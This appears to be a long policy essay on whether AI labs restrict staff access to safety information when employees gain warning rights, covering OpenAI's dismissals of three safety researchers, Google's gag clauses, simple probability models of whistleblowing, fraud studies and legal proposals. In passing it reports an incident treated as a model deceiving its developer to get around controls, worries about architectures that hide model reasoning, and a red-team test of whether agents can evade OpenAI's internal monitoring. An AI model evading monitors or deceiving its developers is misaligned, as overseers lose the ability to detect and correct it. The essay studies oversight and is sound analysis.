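On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They deny being the source of the Astra story and argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They also deny giving the press the news of their dismissals.

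The letter defends each of them separately. Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside contacts while the company was still writing them. Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang's case was unrelated to METR. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and its technical staff had failed to remove that access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

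The dismissed employees also argue that if OpenAI can dismiss people in October for conduct it considered normal in September, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They ask the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a pretext for giving auditors less access.

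OpenAI had already defended its decision. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, the company said on October 1 that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and a research executive told staff in an October 7 memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI's research leaders answered the letter on October 9 in a note reproduced by Financial Express, writing that their investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They added that spirited and highly critical debates about safety happen at OpenAI every day, and that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

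In its reply, OpenAI also accepted part of what the letter proposed. It agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, should commit to keeping its models monitorable, and said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. The research leaders praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas and called the outcome deeply sad. They declined to discuss the evidence because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

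OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for the dismissals. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says a manager told him in person that there was a link. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the mailbox in itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

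The researchers' account is much more detailed, but they would have left out any misconduct they preferred not to mention. The company may have stayed silent because its evidence was weak, or because companies are usually reluctant to publish the faults of former employees. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### A suspected leak and an alleged chilling effect

Both accounts indicate that OpenAI was responding to a suspected leak. The investigation followed a news story containing information OpenAI considered secret, and the investigators were looking for the source. The outsiders in question were researchers at private nonprofits, and SB 53 does not protect reports to them. Neither side mentions a report to the Attorney General or any other authority.

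However, the three also raised concerns internally. If Balesni was a covered employee and reasonably believed that the new designs posed a catastrophic danger, SB 53 might protect what he told a senior executive. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. If a court agreed with him, the case could become one of retaliation for a protected disclosure. But the letter contains no claim of protection under any statute, and OpenAI denies the motive.

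Even then, the case would be about punishment. The published accounts describe phone checks and dismissals but don't mention new limits on what the remaining staff can see. The researchers allege a chilling effect. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is secondhand testimony from someone with a grievance, but it is plausible, because employees who don't know which conversations the company forbids will tend to avoid all of them. OpenAI employees were fairly bold before the dismissals. According to the letter, 394 of them signed a petition that summer on slowing the development of frontier AI.

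The case also makes secrecy about model designs look less harmless, because here the feared danger was the design itself. Employees can warn the public about most dangers from test results alone, without knowing how a model works. But if a new architecture hides a model's reasoning, only people who know about the architecture can warn others before the company builds it. Even if OpenAI limited knowledge of such a design to a small group purely to stay ahead of competitors, it could keep most of its safety staff from learning of the danger in time.

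### The recording device

Less than two weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI had another strong reason to restrict access. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who was then an engineer at the company. Prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, and his lawyers didn't respond to Reuters.

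The search tool matters more for staff access than the recorder. If a company learned that an employee had used such a tool to track its executives, it might well limit each person's searches to documents they need for their work. That would be a sensible precaution against spies, but it would also prevent a safety researcher from coming across another team's incident report.

The effect of SB 53 on OpenAI's access rules will therefore be hard to isolate from late 2026 onward. The arrest, the Astra leak and the July break-ins all give the company reasons to restrict access, and all are more recent than the statute. In early November, OpenAI announced its next step. It said it would raise its rewards for people who report security flaws to as much as $172,000 and have an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, test its defenses, according to the announcement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată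 ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026). Neither measure concerned staff access.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has faced some of the same pressures. Reuters describes both companies as trying to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion leads to breakthroughs. In late October 2026, Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described a less serious breach involving some business contacts and basic user records. If Cathedral is right, Anthropic had a weakness much like the one that exposed OpenAI in 2023, and a similar reason to divide up its channels.

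Anthropic also seems to worry more about leaks of its designs than leaks of its safety findings. When it agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR's staff access close to an employee's, it told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. A lab that mainly feared warnings would be unlikely to give professional evaluators this much access. However, the arrangement doesn't show how many of Anthropic's own employees can see those designs, and a lab could be more open with an outside evaluator than with its staff.

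### Google DeepMind

The best-documented restrictions at Google DeepMind apply to what people do and say after they leave. Former employees told Business Insider that six-month noncompete clauses were common there and that senior researchers had agreed to one-year clauses, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google called the terms standard market practice. The clauses are evidently meant to keep knowledge from competitors, and they don't affect what employees can see while they work there.

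Google's non-disparagement terms are more directly relevant to warnings. On October 21, 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticize Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Current employees in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens of staff had joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform. The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and interviewed two employees, and IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* summarizes its report.

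British law already limits such terms. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement that tries to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. That section might not protect someone who criticizes Google's strategy in general terms. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". If so, the clause discourages employees from speaking out but doesn't change what information they can see.

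Google made some concessions. On October 30 an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and by November 3 it had removed the lifetime restriction from the terms for new hires. It didn't amend existing contracts, although employees wanted it to. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying Google had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

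Kirsch says he had raised the clause in September in a formal protected disclosure, and that Google did nothing. The public concession came only after he and Liguori had gone to the press. If his disclosure legally qualifies as protected, it is the clearest example in the recent history of these three labs, although it concerned a contract term and not a dangerous model. Neither account suggests that Google responded by restricting what its researchers could see.

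## How much a smaller informed group lowers the chance of a warning

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much a smaller informed pool matters, whatever the lab's reason for restricting access. If n employees know about a danger, and each independently reports it with probability q, the chance that at least one warning gets out is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each of n informed employees speaks up with probability q, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table shows how halving the informed group changes that chance for three starting sizes, with q set at 1%.

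| Informed employees | Chance of a warning | Chance after halving the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |

If 1,000 people know about a test result, a lab could shut out half of them and a warning would still be almost certain, but if only ten know, shutting out half cuts the chance nearly in half. Reducing the group from 1,000 people to 300 lowers the chance of a warning only to 95%, while reducing it to five managers lowers the chance to about 5%.

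The smaller q is, the larger a group must be before cutting it has little effect on the chance of a warning. If each informed employee has a 0.1% chance of warning, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one warning, and halving the group lowers that to 39%. For small q the formula is close to 1 − e^(−nq), so the chance depends on nq, the average number of warnings. A warning right that doubles q therefore raises the chance of a warning as long as the lab keeps more than about half of the group informed.

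### If the company chooses how many people to tell

So far n has been fixed, but a company can choose n, and its best choice may depend on q. Aubert and colleagues mentioned this possibility for cartels but did not model it. The model below is an invented illustration, not an estimate of how any lab behaves.

A company has 1,000 staff. Telling n of them about a result is worth ln(n), the natural logarithm of n, so each doubling of the group adds the same amount. A warning costs the company 5 in the same units. Its expected payoff is

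ln(n) − 5 × [1 − (1 − q)^n].

Telling one more person adds about 1/n to the value of sharing. It also adds about 5a(1 − q)^n to the expected cost of a warning, where a = −ln(1 − q), a number almost equal to q. The company keeps telling people until the two are equal:

1/n = 5a(1 − q)^n.

If x = a × n, then (1 − q)^n = e^(−x), and the condition becomes 5xe^(−x) = 1. Its smaller solution is x ≈ 0.259 for any q. The company therefore tells about 0.259/a people, and the chance of a warning is 1 − e^(−0.259), or about 23%.

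The equation also has a larger solution, x ≈ 2.54, where the company's payoff is lowest in that region. Above this value, a warning is already so likely that informing more people adds little risk, and the payoff rises again. The company therefore has to compare the payoff from its best small group with the payoff from telling everyone.

| Willingness to warn (q) | Best small group | Payoff from telling that group | Payoff from telling all 1,000 | Chance of a warning after the better choice |
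|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 52 | 2.80 | 1.94 | 23% |
| 1% | 26 | 2.11 | 1.91 | 23% |
| 2% | 13 | 1.41 | 1.91 | Almost 100% |

If each informed person has a 0.5% chance of giving a warning, for example, telling 52 people is worth ln(52) = 3.95 to the company. A 23% chance of losing 5 is an expected loss of 1.15, which leaves 2.80. Telling everyone is worth 6.91, but a warning is then 99.3% likely, and the expected loss of 4.97 leaves 1.94. The company therefore tells only 52 people.

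Suppose a right to warn doubles each informed employee's chance of giving a warning to 1%. If the company then halves the informed group to 26, the overall chance of a warning stays at 23%, so the restriction cancels the whole gain. If the right raises each employee's chance to 2%, the company would have to confine the result to 13 people to keep the same odds, and that would lose too much of the value of sharing it. The company does better to tell everyone and accept the higher chance of a warning.

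The switch happens at a willingness of about 1.2%. Between about 0.03% and that point, the company adjusts the size of the group to keep the chance of a warning at 23%. A weak warning right could therefore leave the chance of a warning unchanged, while a slightly stronger one would make a warning nearly certain. Real companies wouldn't switch so abruptly, because they don't know q and can't set access separately for each danger. Still, the model is a reason to doubt that a stronger right always leads to more secrecy.

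### How the result depends on the value of sharing

The exact cancellation comes from the logarithm. If the value of sharing levels off faster, the smaller group only partly offsets the greater willingness to warn. Suppose that telling n people is worth 50(1 − 1/n), so the first few people add most of the value and the hundredth adds almost none. When willingness doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the company cuts the group from 51 to 38, and the chance of a warning rises from 23% to 32%. The company doesn't cut further because each additional person it excludes is worth much more than the last.

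If the value of telling more people levels off more slowly, the company can shrink the informed group so much that a warning right makes a warning less likely. Suppose telling n people is worth 0.12√n to the company. If each informed person has a 0.1% chance of warning, the company tells about 226 people, and the chance of a warning is 20%. If the right raises each person's chance to 0.2%, the company tells only about 43, and the chance of a warning falls to 8%.

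We can only guess which shape fits an AI lab. The value of sharing alarming test results probably levels off fast, because few engineers need them for their work. The offset would then be partial, though the informed group would be small to begin with. The value of sharing model designs may level off slowly, but it may also be so high that the lab shares them widely whatever the risk of a warning.

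The damage a warning does to the company matters at least as much. In the logarithmic model, if that damage is less than about 2.7 instead of 5, the company tells everyone, however willing employees are to warn, because the extra risk from telling one more person never exceeds the value of telling her. A law that keeps reports confidential could reduce the damage. Two laws that raise willingness equally could therefore have very different effects on access, depending on how much a report damages the company under each.

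### Fixing the danger

The company in the model can only share or hide its result. A real company can also fix the problem and then tell everyone without risking a warning. If the fix lowers the company's payoff by F, this option is worth ln(1,000) − F, or 6.91 − F. At a willingness of 0.5%, fixing the problem is worth more than telling 52 people without fixing it when F is below about 4.1. At 1%, it is worth more than telling 26 people when F is below about 4.8.

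A company facing a repair bill of 4.5 would therefore hide the danger before the warning right was introduced and fix it afterwards, because the right makes secrecy more expensive. For dangers that are more expensive to fix, the chance of a warning would still be 23%. Because a fixed danger produces no warning, someone who counted only warnings would conclude that the right had done nothing or had even reduced reporting.

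This requires the company to know about the danger and be able to fix it. Some dangers may have no known fix. A company can also avoid running the test, which would leave no employees informed, but the model does not include that choice.

### Employees who differ, and employees who wait

The formula treats all employees as equally willing to warn. Suppose instead that 95 of 100 informed employees each have a 0.1% chance of reporting, and the other five each have a 20% chance. The chance of at least one warning is then 70%. Removing five people from the group at random lowers it only to about 68%, while removing the five most willing lowers it to 9%.

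Vetting could therefore reduce the chance of a warning far more than shrinking the group alone would, but only if managers can tell who would speak up. If they guess badly, their choices will be closer to picking people at random.

Willingness to report can also rise or fall for everyone at once. If employees become afraid together, as Korbak says they did after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, a large informed group offers less protection than the formula implies. For example, if employees are all too frightened to report anything half the time, the chance of a warning can't exceed 50%, even if thousands of people know.

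People may also wait for one another. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Say each informed employee gains b if anybody gives a warning but pays a personal cost c, smaller than b, if she gives it herself. If they all choose the same probability q, each must be indifferent between speaking and leaving it to others:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)].

This gives (1 − q)^(n−1) = c/b, and the chance of at least one warning is

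1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the cost of warning is half the benefit, a group of two produces a warning 75% of the time, a group of ten 54% and a group of 100 just over 50%. Restricting access would then make a warning more likely, because each remaining employee has fewer colleagues to rely on. A warning right still helps by lowering the cost. If it halves the cost, the chance of a warning from a group of ten rises from 54% to 79%.

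Real employees are unlikely to calculate like this, and colleagues can encourage one another to give a warning as well as leave it to someone else. Still, the formula that assumes employees decide independently probably exaggerates the benefit of a very large group, and therefore the harm of making that group somewhat smaller.

### Who brings fraud to light

Nobody has measured n or q at an AI lab. The nearest evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. According to the paper's 2009 draft, Dyck and colleagues started with shareholder lawsuits against companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed those that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news items per case to find out who had first exposed each one.

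In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own board or management exposed the wrongdoing. Employees did so in 17% of these cases, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators accounted for 13% each, auditors for about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%. The employee cases include both lawsuits for which the law offers rewards and other kinds of disclosure, so they don't isolate the effect of protected reports.

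Under the formula, if ten employees had known about each fraud and acted independently, a 17% chance of exposure by an employee would imply a willingness of about 1.8%. If fifty had known, it would be about 0.4%. These estimates are very rough. True willingness could be lower, because Dyck and colleagues could not observe frauds that nobody caught. It could also be higher, because some employees might have spoken later if a journalist had not exposed the fraud first.

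In the draft, having inside information also made a given type of person 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. That supports the worry about restricted access, but the draft compares employees and auditors with outsiders such as journalists. It doesn't test what happens when a company informs 50 employees instead of 100.

The effect also became statistically indistinguishable from zero when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines. They conclude that the cost of gathering information is a barrier only in smaller cases. But outsiders may still miss the largest AI dangers. A big fraud tends to leave traces in a company's accounts, and a short seller can make money by looking for them. A dangerous test result on an unreleased model may leave no trace outside the lab.

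Dyck and colleagues ran a closer test after a referee suggested that employees in flatter organizations are better placed to see what executives do. They found that employees were less likely to be the whistleblowers in industries with more layers of management. This fits the idea that a smaller informed group produces fewer warnings. But the measure describes whole industries rather than individual companies, and employees in steep hierarchies might also speak up less because they are more afraid of their bosses.

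Employees' willingness to report fraud seems to depend strongly on money. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after controlling for regulation and layers of management. The researchers found no evidence that legal protection alone made a difference when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced it in 2002, after the Enron scandal.

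That null result is hard to interpret. Protection may have been too weak to make employees more willing to come forward, which is plausible given that 82% of the named employee whistleblowers said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different responsibilities. The data also cover little more than two years after the law. But the result would be the same if employees did become more willing and companies responded by informing fewer people, as the company in the logarithmic model does.

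### The claim that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud

Advocates of warning rights often use a larger number. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud" in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The numbers match those in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), a survey of fraud investigators. In that survey, tips first revealed 39.1% of frauds and internal audits 16.5%.

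However, employees supplied only 51.5% of the tips, and many of the rest came from customers, suppliers and others. Tips from identified employees therefore revealed about 20% of the frauds, half the figure that Ganz and Koch use. The true share could be somewhat higher, because 14% of tips were anonymous and some of those probably came from staff. The survey also doesn't show that legal protection led to these tips, since many employees would have reported without it.

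Newer data give a similar result. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 fraud cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips revealed 43% of them, and 55% of those tips came from employees, so employee tips revealed about 24% of all cases.

Even these corrected figures are weak evidence about AI labs, because the surveys cover people who enrich themselves at their employer's expense, for example by submitting false invoices. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know, so most tips go to a supervisor or someone else inside the organization. A warning right, by contrast, is meant for dangers that the employer may prefer to keep quiet.

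In ACFE's 2016 survey, 20.4% of whistleblowers went first to law enforcement or a regulator when the suspects were executives or other senior managers, compared with 7.4% of whistleblowers overall. ACFE suggests that fear of retaliation may explain the difference. Employees seem to report outside the organization more often when they suspect senior managers, who then also have the most reason to restrict what others know.

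### Warnings from a divided company

The blood-testing startup Theranos tried to keep its teams apart, but some of its staff still gave warnings. In a talk described in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, former employee Tyler Shultz said that the company discouraged research teams from sharing information. He had also heard of people losing their jobs immediately after they questioned test results. The company was therefore both limiting access and frightening employees.

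Theranos couldn't hide its machines' failures from the people who ran the tests. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, testified that the machines routinely failed quality checks and that staff often got past this by discarding inconvenient data points. Nobody had defined which points they could discard, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. Similarly, an AI lab can hide an evaluation's result from the rest of the company but not from the evaluators. If there are six evaluators and each has a 1% chance of warning, though, the chance that any of them warns is only about 6%.

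Cheung and Shultz made up for some of the secrecy by comparing what they had seen. In April 2014 Shultz sent the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, a long email about problems with the testing, and he shared it with Cheung, who had similar concerns. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported from the trial that the two also raised their concerns over dinner at the home of Shultz's grandfather George, a former secretary of state who sat on the board. Cheung testified that she never approached Holmes herself because Shultz was already in touch with her. This is a mild example of one employee leaving a warning to another, although Cheung tried to tell many other people.

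Conversation between employees matters most when each team has only part of the evidence. Suppose employees can recognize a danger only if they know two separate findings, and each finding reaches 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees at random. On average, only ten people will know both. If each of them has a 1% chance of giving a warning, the chance of at least one warning is about 10%, compared with 63% if the same 100 people had seen both findings. Two employees who each know one finding can combine them by talking, so rules against discussing projects can lower the chance of a warning more than their effect on formal access suggests.

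Knowledge of the fake technology at Theranos apparently spread well beyond those two. *Theranos whistleblowers reflect on failure of the Silicon Valley 'unicorn'* (The Stanford Daily, 2019) reports that they later described it as an "open secret" among employees. If that is right, a fairly large group knew despite the divisions between teams, but too few were willing to speak. A warning right might have helped there more than wider access would have.

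The internal warnings, in the email and at the dinner, did not stop the company. Its claims collapsed after John Carreyrou investigated them for the Wall Street Journal with help from Shultz, Cheung and Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director. Unlike the internal warnings, giving the newspaper confidential information would probably count as leaking. Carreyrou said he could not have broken the story without all three and called Shultz and Cheung's role as corroborating sources "absolutely critical", according to Dark Daily.

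A regulator may be equally reluctant to act on one person's word, especially if that person saw only part of the evidence. If it takes two independent reports to get action, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n−1).

If each informed employee has a 1% chance of reporting, a group of 100 has a 26% chance of producing at least two reports. Halving the group cuts that chance to 9%, while the chance of at least one report falls only from 63% to 39%. With ten informed employees, the chance of at least two reports is about 0.4%. An employee who can show a regulator the evaluation report may not need a second witness, so access to documents can matter as much as the number of people who know.

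## Rules that could keep safety information in circulation

Lawmakers who worry that labs will respond to warning rights with secrecy have options besides dropping the rights. They can change whom the law protects and who may receive a warning, or make labs tell their staff about dangers. They can also arrange for outsiders to learn of a danger that no employee reports. Most of these measures weaken security somewhat, and a determined company could partly evade any of them.

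### Protection that doesn't depend on job duties

SB 53 covers only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and a lab decides who they are, so the lab can make warnings less likely without hiding anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people know about a bad test result. Ten are covered and each have a 1% chance of warning, while the other 90 are unprotected and each have a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one warning is about 17%. If the lab reorganizes so that only three of the ten are still responsible for risk, and the other seven become as cautious as their unprotected colleagues, the chance falls to 12%, even though the same 100 people still know about the result. If the law protected all of them and each had a 1% chance of warning, the chance of at least one warning would be 63%.

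In AIWI's July 2026 guide to AI whistleblowing law, Ganz and Koch recommend protecting all workers involved in AI development. Ideally, they would also protect board members, former employees, job applicants, contractors, and outside firms that assess critical risks, along with those firms' staff. This would cover outside evaluators, whom the federal bill leaves unprotected.

They would also protect people whom a company believes to be whistleblowers or likely to become them. If a manager dropped an employee from a mailing list because she seemed likely to report something, that could then count as retaliation, even if she had not yet reported anything.

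Another of their proposals concerns "duty speech", warnings that employees give as part of their jobs. A safety researcher routinely writes up alarming results, so her employer could argue in court that she was only doing her job rather than whistleblowing. California's section 1102.5 already protects reports of lawbreaking whether or not reporting is part of the job, but Ganz and Koch find that state laws are inconsistent.

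Extending warning rights to more people adds little security risk if they can report only to the same officials as before. It could either increase or reduce staff access to information. A manager would gain nothing by replacing covered staff with uncovered staff in a meeting, but would have some reason to hold a smaller meeting because each person in the room would be more likely to report.

### Retaliation law and company-wide rules

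Retaliation law can deal fairly well with a lab that removes one person's access. If managers stop inviting a researcher to evaluation meetings a week after she writes to the Attorney General, they have arguably reduced her duties, which Ganz and Koch count as retaliation. They also propose presuming retaliation whenever a company takes adverse action within 90 days of a protected report, as California's SB 497 already does for some claims. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), a discrimination case, the US Supreme Court said that leaving someone out of a weekly training lunch that matters for her career might well deter a reasonable employee from complaining. California's courts apply their own test, but a safety researcher could make a similar argument about evaluation meetings.

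A whistleblower would have a much weaker case against a company-wide rule than against one aimed at her. If the lab moved every evaluation report into a folder that only 20 people could open, she would lose the same access as nearly all her colleagues, and the lab could say it was guarding against spies and competitors. Even if she proved that her warning had prompted the rule, a court might restore her access but not her colleagues'.

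Laws against gag policies don't clearly help either. According to the Institute for Law & AI, section 1102.5 also forbids internal policies meant to prevent whistleblowing, and Ganz and Koch want a similar ban in AI statutes. Like SB 53's ban, these apply more clearly to nondisclosure agreements than to limits on which files staff can open. The guide contains no rule about access itself.

To cover the folder, a statute would have to forbid labs from restricting safety information in order to prevent protected disclosures. Labor regulators made a similar argument about motive in their complaint against Google. Motive is hard to prove at a company that really is a target for spies, so the statute could also require labs to record who lost access to a safety report, when and why. An investigator could then check whether the restriction was part of a security plan or came a few days after an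 embarrassing report. The record would pose little security risk if it stayed inside the company. But a lab could avoid explaining its restrictions by limiting access to each new project from the start, as Google did with Dragonfly, because nobody would then lose access.

### Recipients who keep secrets

In the previous section's logarithmic model, a company hides no results if a warning would do it little enough harm. Lawmakers can reduce that harm by choosing who receives warnings. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a formal government channel would partly address companies' fears about trade secrets, especially if it were the only protected route. Ganz and Koch want the agencies that receive reports to keep the information and the whistleblower's identity confidential. They would also give whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures, which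 would help an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law and whose evidence contains a trade secret.

They advise against protecting public disclosure in American law, though they accept that international best practice protects it when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persists after people have reported it. Their stated objection is that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. That objection concerns legal tradition, and perhaps what a legislature would pass, not whether public warnings lead labs to restrict what staff can see.

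The Institute for Law & AI gives a more substantive reason for caution. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a lab could obtain a competitor's weights or algorithms by hiring someone with access to them. Like Achiam, the institute also worries that public disclosures could spread dangerous capabilities.

Confidentiality protects a lab's secrets, but the office that receives a confidential report may still be able to sue the lab. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Whatever led to the suit, his office also receives reports under SB 53, so labs may now worry more about these reports than they did when the law passed. They would worry less about reporting to an agency that couldn't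 sue, but such an agency could also do less about a danger.

A discreet agency may also do nothing, and employees would have trouble finding out. Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that no action will follow. They recommend deadlines like the EU's, which are seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. They also want agencies to have access to AI expertise and to publish anonymized figures on reports and outcomes. Those figures might show a sudden drop in reports after labs tightened access, but there are so few frontier labs that an agency would have to be careful not to identify anyone.

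### Duties to inform staff

A duty to inform staff would directly increase the number of employees who know about a danger. Anthropic took on such a duty voluntarily in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. It promised to give staff with regular clearance summaries of its Capability Reports, which assessed whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold, and its Safeguards Reports, which assessed whether the protections were good enough. Anthropic would remove highly sensitive information from the summaries, but it would give a smaller group of staff minimally redacted reports so that they could raise technical safety considerations.

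Anthropic decided what counted as highly sensitive, and nobody outside the company could enforce its promise. Even so, an engineer on an unrelated team could expect to learn roughly what Anthropic had concluded about a model's dangers.

Version 3, from February 2026, centers on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes. A published report reaches every employee, but it has to leave out more than an internal one. Employees' ability to give warnings therefore depends on whether ordinary staff may read the parts that the company removes before publication. A promise tied to a particular document also lapses when the company stops producing that document, unless the new policy repeats the promise for the replacement.

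SB 53 could make such promises enforceable. If a lab included one in its published safety framework, any employee in California could report a breach under section 1102.5. A lab could avoid this by leaving the promise out or amending the framework later, though it would have to publish and justify a material change.

Chemical plants have had enforceable duties of this kind for decades. Under the US Hazard Communication Standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted in 1983, employers must label hazardous chemicals, train workers and keep a safety data sheet for each one where workers can consult it during their shifts. A manufacturer may withhold a chemical's exact identity if it is a trade secret, but must still describe the chemical's properties and effects on the data sheet and note there that the identity has been withheld. In a medical emergency, the manufacturer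 must tell the treating doctor or nurse the identity immediately. In other cases, health professionals, exposed workers and their representatives can request it in writing if they explain why they need it and agree to keep it confidential.

Lawmakers could adapt this to AI by requiring a short internal sheet for each model that staff are using or testing. The sheet would list the lab's dangerous-capability tests and their results, the safeguards in place and any serious incidents, and it would mark anything left out. It would contain no training recipe and no transcript of a model explaining how to make a nerve agent. A spy who obtained it would learn which models are dangerous and perhaps which safeguards are weak, but couldn't build anything from it.

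The analogy is imperfect, because chemical workers have a right to know about substances that could injure them personally. A lab employee is in no more danger than anyone else from a model that can help plan a cyberattack, so the law would have to rest on public safety instead of workplace safety. The chemical standard also has a loophole, because it makes manufacturers classify hazards from the available evidence but doesn't make them test. A lab under a similar rule could comply with a nearly empty sheet, as we would expect from Arlen's argument about liability, or fill the sheet with phrases too vague to warn anyone. The law would therefore have to require labs to test their models as well as inform employees, and somebody would have to check the quality of the sheets.

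### Incident reports and internal use

SB 53 already requires developers to report some safety information to the state, even if no employee raises a warning and only a few managers know about the problem. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send summaries of those assessments to the office, by default every three months.

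But the company decides whether an event meets the definition, and the definition is narrow. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only if a model had deceived its own developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lab with poor monitoring will also find fewer incidents to report.

Employees can provide a check on incident reporting, because section 1102.5 would protect even an engineer with no safety duties who told the state about an unreported incident. But she would need to know both that the incident happened and that the company hadn't reported it. Federal workplace rules require most larger employers to post a yearly summary of work injuries and show employees the underlying log on request. A similar rule for labs would be a simple way to show staff which incidents had been reported. An engineer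 who remembered an incident that wasn't on the list could then ask about it.

Duties that begin when a company releases a model would come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model, while the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behavior, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An outsider who can only query the finished model can't check those procedures.

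### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators can make up for having few informed employees because reporting is their job. Suppose a team of evaluators has a 30% chance of coming across a particular danger and, if it does, an 80% chance of publishing it. The chance of a warning is then 24%, about the same as if the lab informed 27 more employees who each had a 1% chance of reporting. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that what evaluators can see and publish matters far more than how many evaluators there are.

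On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic explained that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures.

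OpenAI had already run a smaller pilot. From July 21 to August 11, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested whether AI agents could evade the company's internal monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two could read OpenAI's internal codebase, documentation and monitor configuration, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, but the public received only a broad summary.

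On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors, Transluce and Goodfire. The main arrangements differ a good deal.

| Arrangement | People, time and subject | Main limits on access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July 2026 | Two people for three weeks, on monitoring of internal agents | Company devices that stayed on the premises; an escort on site | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it |
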